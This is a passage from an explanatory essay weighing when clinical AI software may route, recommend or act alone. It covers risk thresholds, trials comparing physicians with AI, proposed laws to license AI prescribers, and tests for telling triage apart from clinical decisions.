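MASAI is good evidence that a risk score can be used to decide which scans are worth a second reading. It is weaker evidence for letting software act alone, because a radiologist still read every scan. It also can't separate the effect of the routing from the effect of the detection support. Radiologists may have found the extra cancers mostly because the software marked where to look.

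A threshold tested on one version of the software can also select different patients on the next. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past examinations. The older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. If the cut-off stayed at 10, a routine update would change which women get two readers. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, so over half of these cancers, which radiologists had missed, would still have gone to a single reader.

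Researchers in Norway have proposed going further and removing the radiologist from low-risk scans. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses their study of 30,724 past examinations. The software would read the scans first and send only the high-risk ones to a radiologist. This could cut human reading by about 70% and would miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

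A score can also send patients towards more care. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on women whose mammograms were negative but whom an AI rated as high-risk. Among those who had an additional MRI scan, the rate of "early detection failure" was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. This use is also compatible with a fixed boundary, because the score only adds care. England is starting a trial of AI-aided breast cancer screening with nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

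### Acting unless a clinician objects

So far the software has had two choices, to act or to hand over. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control*, propose a third for managing chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. Their design has three outcomes:

- The software acts alone on operational tasks, such as booking a follow-up visit or sending a refill reminder, if its confidence is high and the patient resembles those it has learned from.
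- The software proposes a clinical action and carries it out unless a clinician responds within a set time. The example is a standard increase in medication that guidelines support.
- The software presents the case and does nothing until a clinician decides. This applies to new medications, unusual patients, low confidence and anything above a set level of risk.

The dizzy patient's message would probably fall under both the first outcome and the last. The software could move the visit, but the dizziness, as a new symptom, would put the dose question above the risk threshold. Singh and colleagues begin with something close to a fixed boundary, since only operational tasks are in the first group at the start. They expect the software to gain autonomy over more decisions as it builds a record, much as Utah's prescription renewal pilot reduces review in phases.

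The middle outcome addresses a real problem. Clinicians often leave patients on a treatment that isn't working, which researchers call therapeutic inertia. A patient whose blood pressure stays high for months is harmed even though nobody made an obvious mistake, and if doing nothing is the default, nobody counts that harm. If a system raised the dose unless someone objected, a person would at least have to decide to leave it unchanged.

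But a clinician's silence is weak evidence of consent. The clinician may agree, or may be with another patient, off duty or facing 60 other proposals. Suppose the software's proposals are wrong for 3% of patients, and clinicians open half of the proposals in time. Even if they correct every mistake they see, 1.5% of patients will get a wrong treatment that no clinician considered. The default saves time only when clinicians don't read the proposals, which are the source of the risk. It also lets the most proposals through unread when staff are busiest.

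Treating a clinician's silence as approval would fail the World Medical Association's requirement that a physician review AI outputs before they affect care. It would also conflict with the stronger version of the accountability argument, because the clinician named on the record may never have considered the case. A safer default would be to pass an unanswered proposal to a second clinician when the time runs out, though this would cost more.

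Singh and colleagues estimate that software could carry out at least 70% of routine scheduling and outreach on its own. They simulated how their software learns to choose treatments, but did not include clinicians responding to its proposals. It is therefore unknown how many proposals would take effect by default without a clinician reading them.

### Several models before a person

Another way to save clinicians' time is to have more capable models recheck what cheaper ones flag, as Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) propose in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*. Cheap language models identify the topic and choose the route. Mid-priced models screen everything for possible problems, and the most capable models examine only the ambiguous or risky cases. People review the cases that remain unresolved or have high stakes. Zabolotnii and colleagues object to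 sending the mid-priced models' alarms straight to staff because too many false alarms would overload them.

Their design reverses the rule that software may add human attention but never remove it. Here a stronger model can clear a case that a weaker one flagged. To see what that costs, take 10,000 messages, 100 of them serious, and two models that each flag 95% of the serious messages and 20% of the harmless ones. If their mistakes are independent, clinicians would see roughly the following:

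| Arrangement | Serious messages seen, of 100 | Harmless messages seen, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 95 | 1,980 |
| Both models must flag the message | 90 | 396 |
| Either model can flag the message | nearly 100 | 3,564 |

The best way to combine the two models' flags depends on the costs in the reject rule. Suppose a review costs 5 units, a missed serious message costs 1,000, and reviewers make no mistakes. Requiring both flags is then better, with a total cost of about 12,200, compared with about 18,600 for accepting either flag, mostly from reading harmless messages. If a missed message costs 10,000 instead, accepting either flag is better, at about 20,800 compared with about 99,900 for requiring both.

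*PRISM-Consult* (Levine, Santerre and colleagues, 2025) leans towards the second arrangement. Its router for emergency departments reads the first events in a patient's visit and chooses among specialist models for areas such as the heart or lungs. When the router is uncertain, it consults several models, and the design calls for lower thresholds for life-threatening causes. Both the heart and lung models might therefore assess a patient with chest pain, even if one is clearly the more likely match.

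### When the probability is wrong

All of this depends on *p*, which software only estimates. Chow's rule is optimal only when the exact probabilities are known, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. A clinic that used separate thresholds would treat appointments and doses differently after all, but for statistical reasons.

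The estimates only have to put each case on the correct side of the threshold. If the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. But the thresholds for serious decisions lie close to 100%, where checking the estimates takes a lot of data. If software makes no mistakes in *n* test cases, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/*n*. To show an error rate below 0.5%, a clinic would therefore need about 600 cases without a mistake, more than twice as many as Shifa, Ali and Foulger had for GPT-4o.

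Good average results can also hide bad results for a small group. A model that is right on 99% of 1,000 messages could be right on 99.5% of the 950 from patients writing in their first language but on only 89.5% of the other 50. The smaller group would then have more than half of the mistakes, and the model would still pass a test of overall calibration.

A patient may also belong to a group the model wasn't trained on. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons for a model to abstain. In ambiguity rejection, the model can't distinguish between the possible answers, perhaps because the data lack a necessary fact. In novelty rejection, the case differs too much from the training examples. A confidence score can help with ambiguity, but it may be high even when the case is novel. If a clinic began treating pregnant women, a model trained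 before then might keep giving 99% scores to advice that is wrong in pregnancy. Singh and colleagues therefore want a separate check that sends unusual patients to a clinician, whatever the model's confidence.

Calibration can also fail during a single patient's visit. Levine and colleagues warn that probabilities sound for one suspected cause can become unreliable if the real cause is something else. For example, early tests for a heart attack can steer a model towards more heart tests when the patient has a clot in the lung.

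The problem is harder when a relevant fact never reaches the software. Mozannar and Sontag note that the expert may have information the model lacks, and they construct a case in which no amount of data would let the model separate two groups that the expert can tell apart. The model can still learn that experts do better with a recognizable type of case, and defer every case of that type to them. For example, if nurses had usually done better with messages that report dizziness without naming the drug, a router could learn to send them every such message.

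It can't do this if nothing in the message hints at the missing fact. Suppose the dizzy patient fell in the bathroom that morning and didn't mention it. The message looks like hundreds of others from patients who turned out fine, so the model gives it the same score. A nurse reading the same message has no more information. The nurse can call and ask, but may not with 60 messages to answer. Software could ask a follow-up question too, as Google's g-AMIE did in its interviews. The missing fact is therefore an objection to routing on a single message more than to routing by risk.

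### Who decides what a mistake costs

Even a perfectly accurate *p* would not determine *C*. In his earlier 1957 work on character recognition, Chow described the weights for the consequences of a decision as "preassigned". Someone chooses them before the calculation starts, and data on accuracy cannot supply them.

If screening finds six cancers per 1,000 women, the Norwegian proposal, which would miss 2.7% of them, would miss about one cancer for every 6,000 women screened. With two radiologists per scan, those women need 12,000 readings, and the software would save about 8,400 of them. Leaving aside any cancers the software finds that radiologists would have missed, the proposal is worthwhile only if saving those readings does more good than one missed cancer does harm. A screening program with too few radiologists to read its scans on time might accept that exchange, but one with plenty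 might not, and a woman whose cancer was missed probably would not.

The people who choose the numbers usually don't bear both the expense of review and the harm from mistakes. A telehealth company pays for the review, while the patient suffers most of the harm. A company that counted only its own expenses would set *C* too low and so keep too many cases. Singh and colleagues would take some of this choice away from the software by having clinical and regulatory requirements set the risk thresholds. But a regulator setting those thresholds still has to weigh a fall or a missed seizure drug against a nurse's time.

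The cost of review also changes with the workload. If a long queue raised *r* from 5 to 20, with *C* at 1,000 and a perfect reviewer, the threshold would fall from 99.5% to 98%. Lowering the threshold is efficient because waiting has become more harmful. But two patients with the same message could then get different treatment because one wrote on a busy Monday, and a clinic that hired too few nurses could use the formula to justify sending them fewer cases.

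The fixed boundary can even go into the same inequality. Let *A* be the cost of having nobody who considered the case and can answer for it. Software should then act alone only if

(1 − *p*)*C* + *A* < *r* + *eC*

With *C* at 1,000, *r* at 5 and *e* at 2%, the right-hand side is 25. If *A* is 25 or more, the software should never act alone, even when it is certain to be right. If *A* is 2, the confidence threshold rises only from 97.5% to 97.7%. Supporters of routing by risk can accept this version and argue that *A* is small for a routine refill and large for stopping a seizure drug. A strict supporter of the boundary would refuse to assign *A* a value, because the patient is owed a clinician who is accountable for the decision.

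## The case for letting software make some reserved decisions alone

A patient may be owed an accountable clinician but have no way to reach one. Some physicians and economists would therefore let autonomous systems (software whose output takes effect without a clinician approving the case) make certain reserved decisions. They would limit this to decisions on which the software has proved at least as good as the care patients would otherwise get.

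High blood pressure is a common example. According to the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which held a workshop on autonomous care in November 2025, nearly half of US adults have the condition. Only one in four patients has it under control, although the drugs are generally cheap and work well. Finding the right dose often takes several adjustments, and each one normally has to wait for a clinician.

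Software can shorten that wait. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a 2023 randomized trial of one reserved decision, changing insulin doses for patients with type 2 diabetes. Patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted it.

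In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the economist Alon Bergman cites the shortage of physicians as a reason to let software make some decisions alone. Software can help each clinician treat more patients, but the total still depends on the number of clinicians. Bergman thinks only software that handles some care with little or no supervision can make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians. One example is a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians and has hardly anyone left to supervise the software.

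Clinicians also make mistakes, sometimes on questions with a settled answer. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor playing a patient who had felt tired and short of breath after a walk. Only 12% of the physicians chose the correct response, a full dose of aspirin and referral to an emergency department. Most (62%) chose an urgent stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have seen the patient again in a week. After the physicians consulted GPT-4, their average score on four questions about the case rose from 47% to 65% when the actor was a white man and from 63% to 80% when the actor was a Black woman.

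### When a human check lowers accuracy

In August 2026, JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues. They argue that on cognitive tasks such as diagnosis, software alone is likely to do better than a physician using software, so adding a physician could harm patients even where physicians are plentiful.

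This can happen because a reviewer changes right answers as well as wrong ones. With *p* again standing for the probability that the software is right, let *f* be the share of its mistakes that the reviewer corrects and *b* the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. Review raises accuracy only if

*f*(1 − *p*) > *bp*

Suppose a physician corrects 40% of the software's mistakes and changes 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. If the software is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, the physician corrects 80 mistakes and introduces 24, so review helps. If the software is right in 950, the physician corrects 20 mistakes and introduces about 28, so review makes the results slightly worse even though the physician is just as careful.

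The essay's main evidence for this pattern is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. As Medical Economics reports, people and AI did better together when the people had been the better of the two, and worse than the AI alone when the AI had been better. Emanuel and colleagues give two reasons. People tend to distrust advice from algorithms, experts most of all, and physicians may lose skills that they leave to software. (Two of the essay's four authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.)

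Accuracy in this sense counts every mistake equally, so a physician who corrected 20 dangerous errors and introduced 28 trivial ones would lower accuracy while helping patients. The argument also does not refute the view that a clinician should consider each case for the sake of accountability, but it implies that patients would sometimes get worse decisions as a result.

### Eye screening without an eye doctor

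Software already makes one kind of diagnostic decision alone. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and finding and treating the damage early can prevent much of the resulting blindness. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening result for this damage without a clinician interpreting the retinal image.

Clinic staff photograph both of the patient's eyes. If the pictures are good enough, the software reports whether it has detected more than mild disease. It recommends seeing an eye specialist if it has and returning in 12 months if it has not, but it does not choose a treatment.

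Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the software in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinal disease at ten primary care sites. Staff there had no experience of eye photography and received a few hours of training. For comparison, specialist photographers took wider images and scans of the same eyes, and an independent reading center graded them. The software's sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it identified, was 87.2%, above the preset minimum of 85%. Its specificity, the share of the others it correctly cleared, was 90.7%, above the preset minimum of 82.5%. It gave a result for 96% of patients.

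A sensitivity of 87% means that about one diseased patient in eight gets a false all-clear. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many patients would otherwise see a specialist. Suppose 240 of 1,000 patients have the disease. The software would find about 209 of them. If specialists never made a mistake but only half the patients saw one, they would find about 120.

Later evidence supports giving attendance this much weight. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with 164 young people with diabetes. All of those offered the AI examination at their diabetes clinic completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist had an examination within six months. Among patients with an abnormal AI result, 64% then saw a specialist. That is a large improvement,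 but more than a third of the patients who most needed a specialist still did not see one.

Clinics have been slow to adopt AI eye screening, even though the software is allowed to act alone. In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, Kevin Wu and colleagues (2023) found only about 15,000 claims for it over roughly five years in the United States, where more than 30 million people have diabetes.

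### Reporting normal chest X-rays

European regulation allows something similar for chest X-rays. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports X-rays as normal without a radiologist when it is highly confident that they show nothing abnormal. Radiologists read the rest. ChestLink applies the reject rule with a very high threshold, and only to the answer "normal".

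Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) estimated the effect of such a system in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, using past X-rays of 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones, a modest saving of about 8% of the total workload. The results did not affect any patient's care, and anyone considering such a system would need to weigh the ten misses against what radiologists did with the time saved.

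### Physicians with and without a language model

Language models are much harder to test than eye cameras because they can answer almost any question. Researchers have mostly tested them by giving physicians written cases, called vignettes, and comparing the physicians' answers with and without a model's help.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran an early randomized trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, in late 2023. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Graders gave credit for the reasoning and the next steps as well as the final diagnosis. Access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to the physicians' scores, although GPT-4 working alone scored much higher than either group.

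One explanation was that the physicians did not know how to use a chatbot well. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* by changing how clinicians and the software worked together. Seventy clinicians used a customized GPT-4 on the same cases as the earlier trial. The trial group determined whether the clinician or the software analyzed each case first. The software then listed where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, and criticized each diagnosis.

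| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, Gallo and colleagues, median scores | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, average scores | 75% | 85% if the AI went first, 82% if it went second | 87% |

With the new design, the gap between assisted clinicians and the AI alone was small enough to be due to chance. That weakens the claim that a human partner necessarily makes the results worse. But the benefit was uneven. When the AI gave a second opinion, clinicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

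The AI's opinion was also less independent than it looked. When clinicians went first, the AI's supposedly separate list contained all three of their initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases checked, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Clinicians who treat such a system's agreement as confirmation may only be seeing their own opinion repeated.

Another 2025 trial by Goh's group tested 92 physicians on treatment and other management decisions instead of diagnosis. GPT-4 improved the physicians' answers, but physicians using it did no better than GPT-4 alone.

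All these trials used GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on 100 cases in ten specialties, based on real questions that primary care physicians had sent to specialists at Stanford. Physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm each would do. The scoring penalizes recommending a harmful action or leaving out a necessary one, and gives severe errors the most weight.

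The latest version of the study includes a randomized trial from April 2026. Each of 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked. Physicians wrote better plans with access to AI, but these still scored below the plans of leading models alone. Those who used the supplied chatbot exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average, and often left its good recommendations out of their plans.

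Emanuel and colleagues could cite this as evidence for autonomy. Yet if the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' plans and the model's. The physicians knew things the model had missed, and removing them would lose that knowledge. But if they stay and keep using the model as they do now, much of its knowledge is lost. Mandatory review may therefore be worse than software alone in one clinic and better in another, depending on how physicians and software work together.

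### What written cases leave out

Whoever writes a vignette decides which facts to include. A vignette about the dizzy patient would either include the fall the patient didn't mention or leave it out, whereas part of a clinician's work is to discover it. Vignettes can measure how physicians or software use the facts, but usually not whether they would have obtained them.

Simulated interviews do test this, and Google's AMIE performs well in them. However, the patients are actors who know their script, and they don't take the wrong tablet afterwards or fail to collect the right one. *Beyond autonomy* objects that the original AMIE study gave the system unlimited time, a text-only setting and no clinical responsibility. Comparisons can also put the physicians at a disadvantage. In one described by Medical Economics, Microsoft's diagnostic system was right about four times as often as physicians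 on 56 difficult cases, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

A trial in Kenya shows that a better plan does not always lead to a better outcome. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* describes a 2025 study of nearly 40,000 visits to clinics run by Penda Health, in which an AI assistant reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then measured patient outcomes in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care after a three-year diploma, to work with or without the assistant, and enrolled 9,691 patients.

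Officers with the assistant were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of patients whose officers did not have the assistant. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant (95% confidence interval, 45% lower to 8% higher). The trial did not establish a benefit, though a modest one is possible. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji, a hospital physician in San Francisco, cites this result against the JAMA essay because the measurable steps improved but the outcome did not.

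Supporters of autonomy can answer that patients might have done better if the software had acted alone. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's most serious warnings and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but the officers fully followed only about 20%. The officers may instead have ignored advice that made little difference, since most of these patients recover anyway. The trial can't show which explanation is right because no group of patients received care from the software alone.

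### Proposals to license software

Even strong evidence would not give software the legal authority to prescribe. Arizona congressman David Schweikert's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238) would change federal law so that AI could qualify as a practitioner who may prescribe drugs, if both the FDA and the state concerned authorized it. The physician Stephan Fihn pointed out to MedPage Today that the bill does not limit the drugs or settings, or specify whether a physician must review prescriptions (*Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs*, carried by ABC News, 2025).

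Schweikert introduced H.R. 238 in January 2025, after a similar 2023 bill died in committee, and it has made no progress since. It had no cosponsors by April 2026, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 238* (2026), and Modern Action still listed it in committee in August. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

State bills go into more detail. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from a conservative think tank, compares AI to nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose professions also began with supervised practice. Iowa's version, House Study Bill 766, would license companies to run clinical AI, including systems that diagnose, treat and prescribe without supervision of each case. BillTrack50's *IA HSB766* (2026) summarizes its terms:

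- A new board would set safety benchmarks at or above the performance of a reasonably prudent clinician in the same specialty.
- Licenses would be provisional for the first two years, and the board could restrict a company's services during that time.
- Companies with the two highest levels of autonomy could prescribe drugs other than controlled substances.
- Each of those companies would name a medical director responsible for safety procedures and for when to escalate a case.

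Some of the other terms favor companies. Only one of the board's eleven seats would be reserved for a physician. The board could not materially restrict licensees without a two-thirds vote and published evidence of a risk to patients. If it missed the deadline for deciding on an application, usually 90 days, it would have to issue a provisional license to any company that swore it met the requirements, so a busy board might license software it had not finished evaluating.

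The medical director would not practice medicine in individual encounters. The state could therefore question someone about the system, but no one would have considered the dizzy patient's case. Defenders of a fixed boundary object to this gap. The comparison with nurse practitioners fails because a nurse practitioner does consider the case.

At a hearing in March 2026, only Cicero's lobbyist spoke for the Iowa bill, arguing that it would help underserved areas (Iowa Public Radio, *House bill would expand AI use in health care*, 2026). An independent physicians' group wanted a trained human as a safety check. The bill was still in committee at its last recorded action, on April 1. A similar Idaho bill had not left committee by March 27 (BillTrack50, *ID H0945*, 2026). Delaware may instead bar AI from being licensed as a nurse, physician or physician assistant. Its House passed a bill to do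 so, which had gone to a Senate committee by January (American College of Surgeons, 2026).

Academic proposals would require more evidence before the software acts alone. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) proposes that AI pass examinations and then work under supervision at accredited centers, in a kind of residency. A digital licensing board would define the AI's permitted functions, retest it every year, and suspend or revoke licenses. An editorial on the plan, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, calls it a "clever thought experiment" and warns that it would be hard to define who is responsible.

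Bergman, Robert Wachter and Emanuel published a related scheme in JAMA in April 2026. Bergman told Penn LDI that the AI would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on every part of the US medical licensing examination. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its work. A new federal office, which Congress has not created, would license it for particular tasks in a particular setting, for one or two years at a time. In Bergman's example of a rural clinic, the license might cover taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing. So even this plan could start with limits close to the fixed boundary, and the dizzy patient would still need a clinician to change the dose.

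### From photographs to conversations

Critics accept that eye screening works but deny that it is a precedent for a chatbot that prescribes. IDx-DR receives the same kind of photograph every time, checks for one disease and can give only a few results, so a test on several hundred patients covers most of the cases it will be used on. A patient's message to a chatbot can be about anything, and the software may have to decide which question to answer before answering it. According to Bressman and colleagues, the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks.

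There is direct evidence that open-ended input makes language models less reliable. Wu and colleagues rewrote each of their cases in ten ways that specialists agreed should not affect the recommendations. Every model did worse on the rewritten cases. Updates can also change a model's answers. When Goh and colleagues repeated their chest pain questions on the versions of ChatGPT available in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test within two or three days instead of the emergency department, a mistake it had not made before but most of the physicians had. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, also used chest pain as his example when he told Axios that physicians have to stay in the loop (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026).

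The difference between photographs and conversations is a matter of degree, however, and designers can narrow it. They could limit prescription-renewal software to certain drugs and have it ask every patient the same questions. Mesko (2026), in *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, expects autonomous prescribing to begin this way, with stable chronic conditions or a short list of skin treatments, and to widen as evidence accumulates. Evidence from each narrow task would support automating that task but provide little support for automating the next.

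### Rare but severe errors

A lower error rate can also hide a larger number of severe errors. Suppose clinicians make 600 mistakes in 10,000 decisions and software makes 300. If 2% of the clinicians' mistakes are severe and 10% of the software's are, the clinicians make 12 severe errors and the software makes 30. The software may also repeat the same mistake at every clinic that uses it, because they all run the same model, while one physician's bad habit affects only that physician's patients.

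Wu and colleagues measured severe errors separately for this reason. The models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy infusion and wanted to continue treatment. A weaker model's plan was to give the next dose cautiously, with drugs to prevent another reaction, while a stronger model's was to withhold the dose and refer her urgently to an allergist.

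More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an essential test. Patients can't easily notice these, because an incomplete plan looks much like a complete one. The percentages are not injury rates, though, and the strict grading could count an action as missing if the model had only implied it.

### Better than what?

Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary clinician who did nothing. Doing nothing risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model did. This is a strong argument for even a mediocre model when a patient has no access to care. But doing nothing was not the alternative for the patients in these cases, because a primary care physician had already examined them and written to a specialist.

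The two sides tend to choose different comparisons. Participants in PHTI's workshop wanted to judge software against the care that patients in a particular place actually receive, which may be poor or nonexistent. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant test is whether physicians do better with AI than without it, which leaves out software acting alone. Emanuel and colleagues compare software alone with physicians who use it. The same system could improve on the care available in a particular place and still do worse alone than physicians who use it.

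It is fair to compare software with no care only while patients have no other care available. Some workshop participants thought that poorly resourced health systems might accept less evidence because their alternatives are worse. But once the software was running cheaply, a clinic would have less reason to look for a physician, and the lack of care that justified the software could become permanent. Wachter has argued that AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class", and that the top tier will be care from physicians aided by AI. Emanuel, who wrote the licensing plan with Wachter, thinks AI alone will provide the better care.

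The comparison can change within a day. At midnight, the dizzy patient may have only the software, and a careful answer about the tablet could be much better than a guess. By noon, the same clinic may have a nurse available. A license based on what patients would otherwise get would have to let the software answer at midnight but require it to hand the same message to the nurse at noon.

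## Where sorting ends and deciding begins: tests and laws

All three positions depend on knowing when software has decided something. A fixed boundary protects nobody if a company can label any decision as routing, and a license for software has to name the decisions it covers. Routing by risk requires a clinic to rate the harm each wrong action would do, and a clinic that believes it is only sorting mail will probably rate that harm too low.

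Five requests show where the difficulty lies. Two are the dizzy patient's, to move a visit and to skip a dose. Other patients want to renew a drug they have taken for years without trouble, report chest pain, and ask what a blood test result means. Suppose all five arrive at seven in the evening, and the clinic's software handles them as follows:

- It moves the visit from Thursday to Friday.
- It sends the renewal to a pharmacy.
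- It puts the dose question in a queue that nurses open at nine the next morning.
- It puts the chest pain report in the same queue.
- It answers the question about the result with a standard page on that test.

None of this looks like a diagnosis. A company could describe everything except the renewal as routing or general information.

### Five tests on five requests

The table applies five possible tests for telling a decision from mere sorting.

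| What the software does | Does it infer something about this patient? | Does it change care? | Can staff undo it in time? | Would a person need a license? | Does anyone look again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the visit | No | Slightly | Yes | No | Yes, at the visit |
| Renews the drug | Yes, that it is still suitable | Depends on the comparison | Usually | Yes | A pharmacist |
| Leaves the dose question until morning | Yes, that it can wait | Yes, for tonight | No | Yes, to judge that it can wait | A nurse, too late |
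| Leaves the chest pain until morning | Yes, that it can wait | Yes, by delaying it | Perhaps not | Yes, to judge that it can wait | A nurse, perhaps too late |
| Sends a page about the test | Not openly | Only if the patient acts on it | Usually | Not to send the page | Nobody |

Of the tests, the inference test has been published in the most detail. In *The Inference Line*, Salazar classifies any health care AI tool by whether its output is a clinical inference. Tools whose output is not, such as note-taking software, are called care-enablement. The rest either inform a clinician, who makes every final decision, or act within limits a clinician has set, without approval of each case.

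Salazar classifies "agentic routing" as non-clinical, along with scheduling. That fits a router that sorts only by topic and feeds queues that staff open equally soon, but not one that sorts by urgency, because "this can wait until tomorrow" is a conclusion about the patient's body. Applied strictly, Salazar's test would reclassify many routers as clinical.

A harder case for the inference test is a router that infers nothing about urgency. It labels the dizzy patient's message "medication question", and staff at the clinic open that queue at nine in the morning. Whoever set up the queue decided that medication questions can wait overnight. That decision resembles a standing order, except that no nurse checks whether it fits this patient.

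Whether the software changes care depends on what that care is compared with, although this test seems more practical. A patient who gets a renewal takes the same tablet as last month, so in one sense nothing has changed. But the tablets would have run out without the renewal, so the software has prolonged the treatment by perhaps 90 days. If the patient's kidneys have got worse in the meantime, the harm comes from continuing the treatment unchanged.

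A test of whether staff can undo an action in time is easier to apply. The nurses open their queue 14 hours after the messages arrive. The dizzy patient goes to bed after three hours, so the nurses' answer will come too late, but they can still correct a visit booked for the wrong day. The test appeals to people who would route by risk, since it treats a decision as serious when the damage is hard to repair. But it makes the boundary depend on opening hours, so the same route would count as a decision at seven in the evening and as sorting at ten in the morning.

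An advantage of the license test is that it can draw on existing law, such as California's limits on receptionists and medical assistants. A receptionist may not judge urgency, but may follow a rule that everyone who mentions chest pain speaks to a nurse immediately, because following it requires no judgment. Deciding that one patient's pain is only a pulled muscle would require a license. Under this test, software may likewise apply the rule but not make exceptions to it.

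The last test concerns the clinic more than the software. A second look helps only if a qualified person sees the whole message in time. The pharmacist who fills the renewal is qualified and can check for drug interactions, but sees the prescription and not the patient's message, so would miss it if the patient had added "my ankles have been swelling".

### A symptom in the billing queue

A hypothetical patient writes, "You charged me twice for my visit on the 3rd. My chest has felt tight since this morning." The router labels the message "billing" and sends it to the billing office. A clerk opens it on Monday, refunds the second charge and closes the request.

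This route passes four of the five tests. The software inferred nothing about the patient's heart and changed no treatment. Passing on a billing complaint requires no license, and staff could easily have moved the message if anyone had noticed the mistake. The route fails only the last test, because the one person who checked it was a clerk who is not allowed to judge symptoms.

By sending the message there, the software in effect decided that no clinician needed to see it. A triage nurse who read the message and left it until Monday would have produced the same result, and a licensing board could ask that nurse to explain the decision.

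The decision here was to send messages labelled "billing" only to people without clinical training. The software's mislabelling can fairly be called an error, since nobody weighed the chest pain and found it unimportant, but it caused harm only because the label kept clinicians from seeing the message. In a clinic where a nurse also skims every message within the hour, the same mistaken label does no harm.

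So the label's accuracy isn't enough to judge the routing, because "billing" correctly describes half of the message. A clinic could fix the route by sending a copy to a nurse whenever the text mentions anything besides the bill.

### When a score is itself the decision

In a case about credit, Europe's highest court considered how much a preliminary step can settle. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way.

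The dispute in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when a lender refused a woman a loan. The lender had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA told her her score and, in general terms, how it was calculated, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts.

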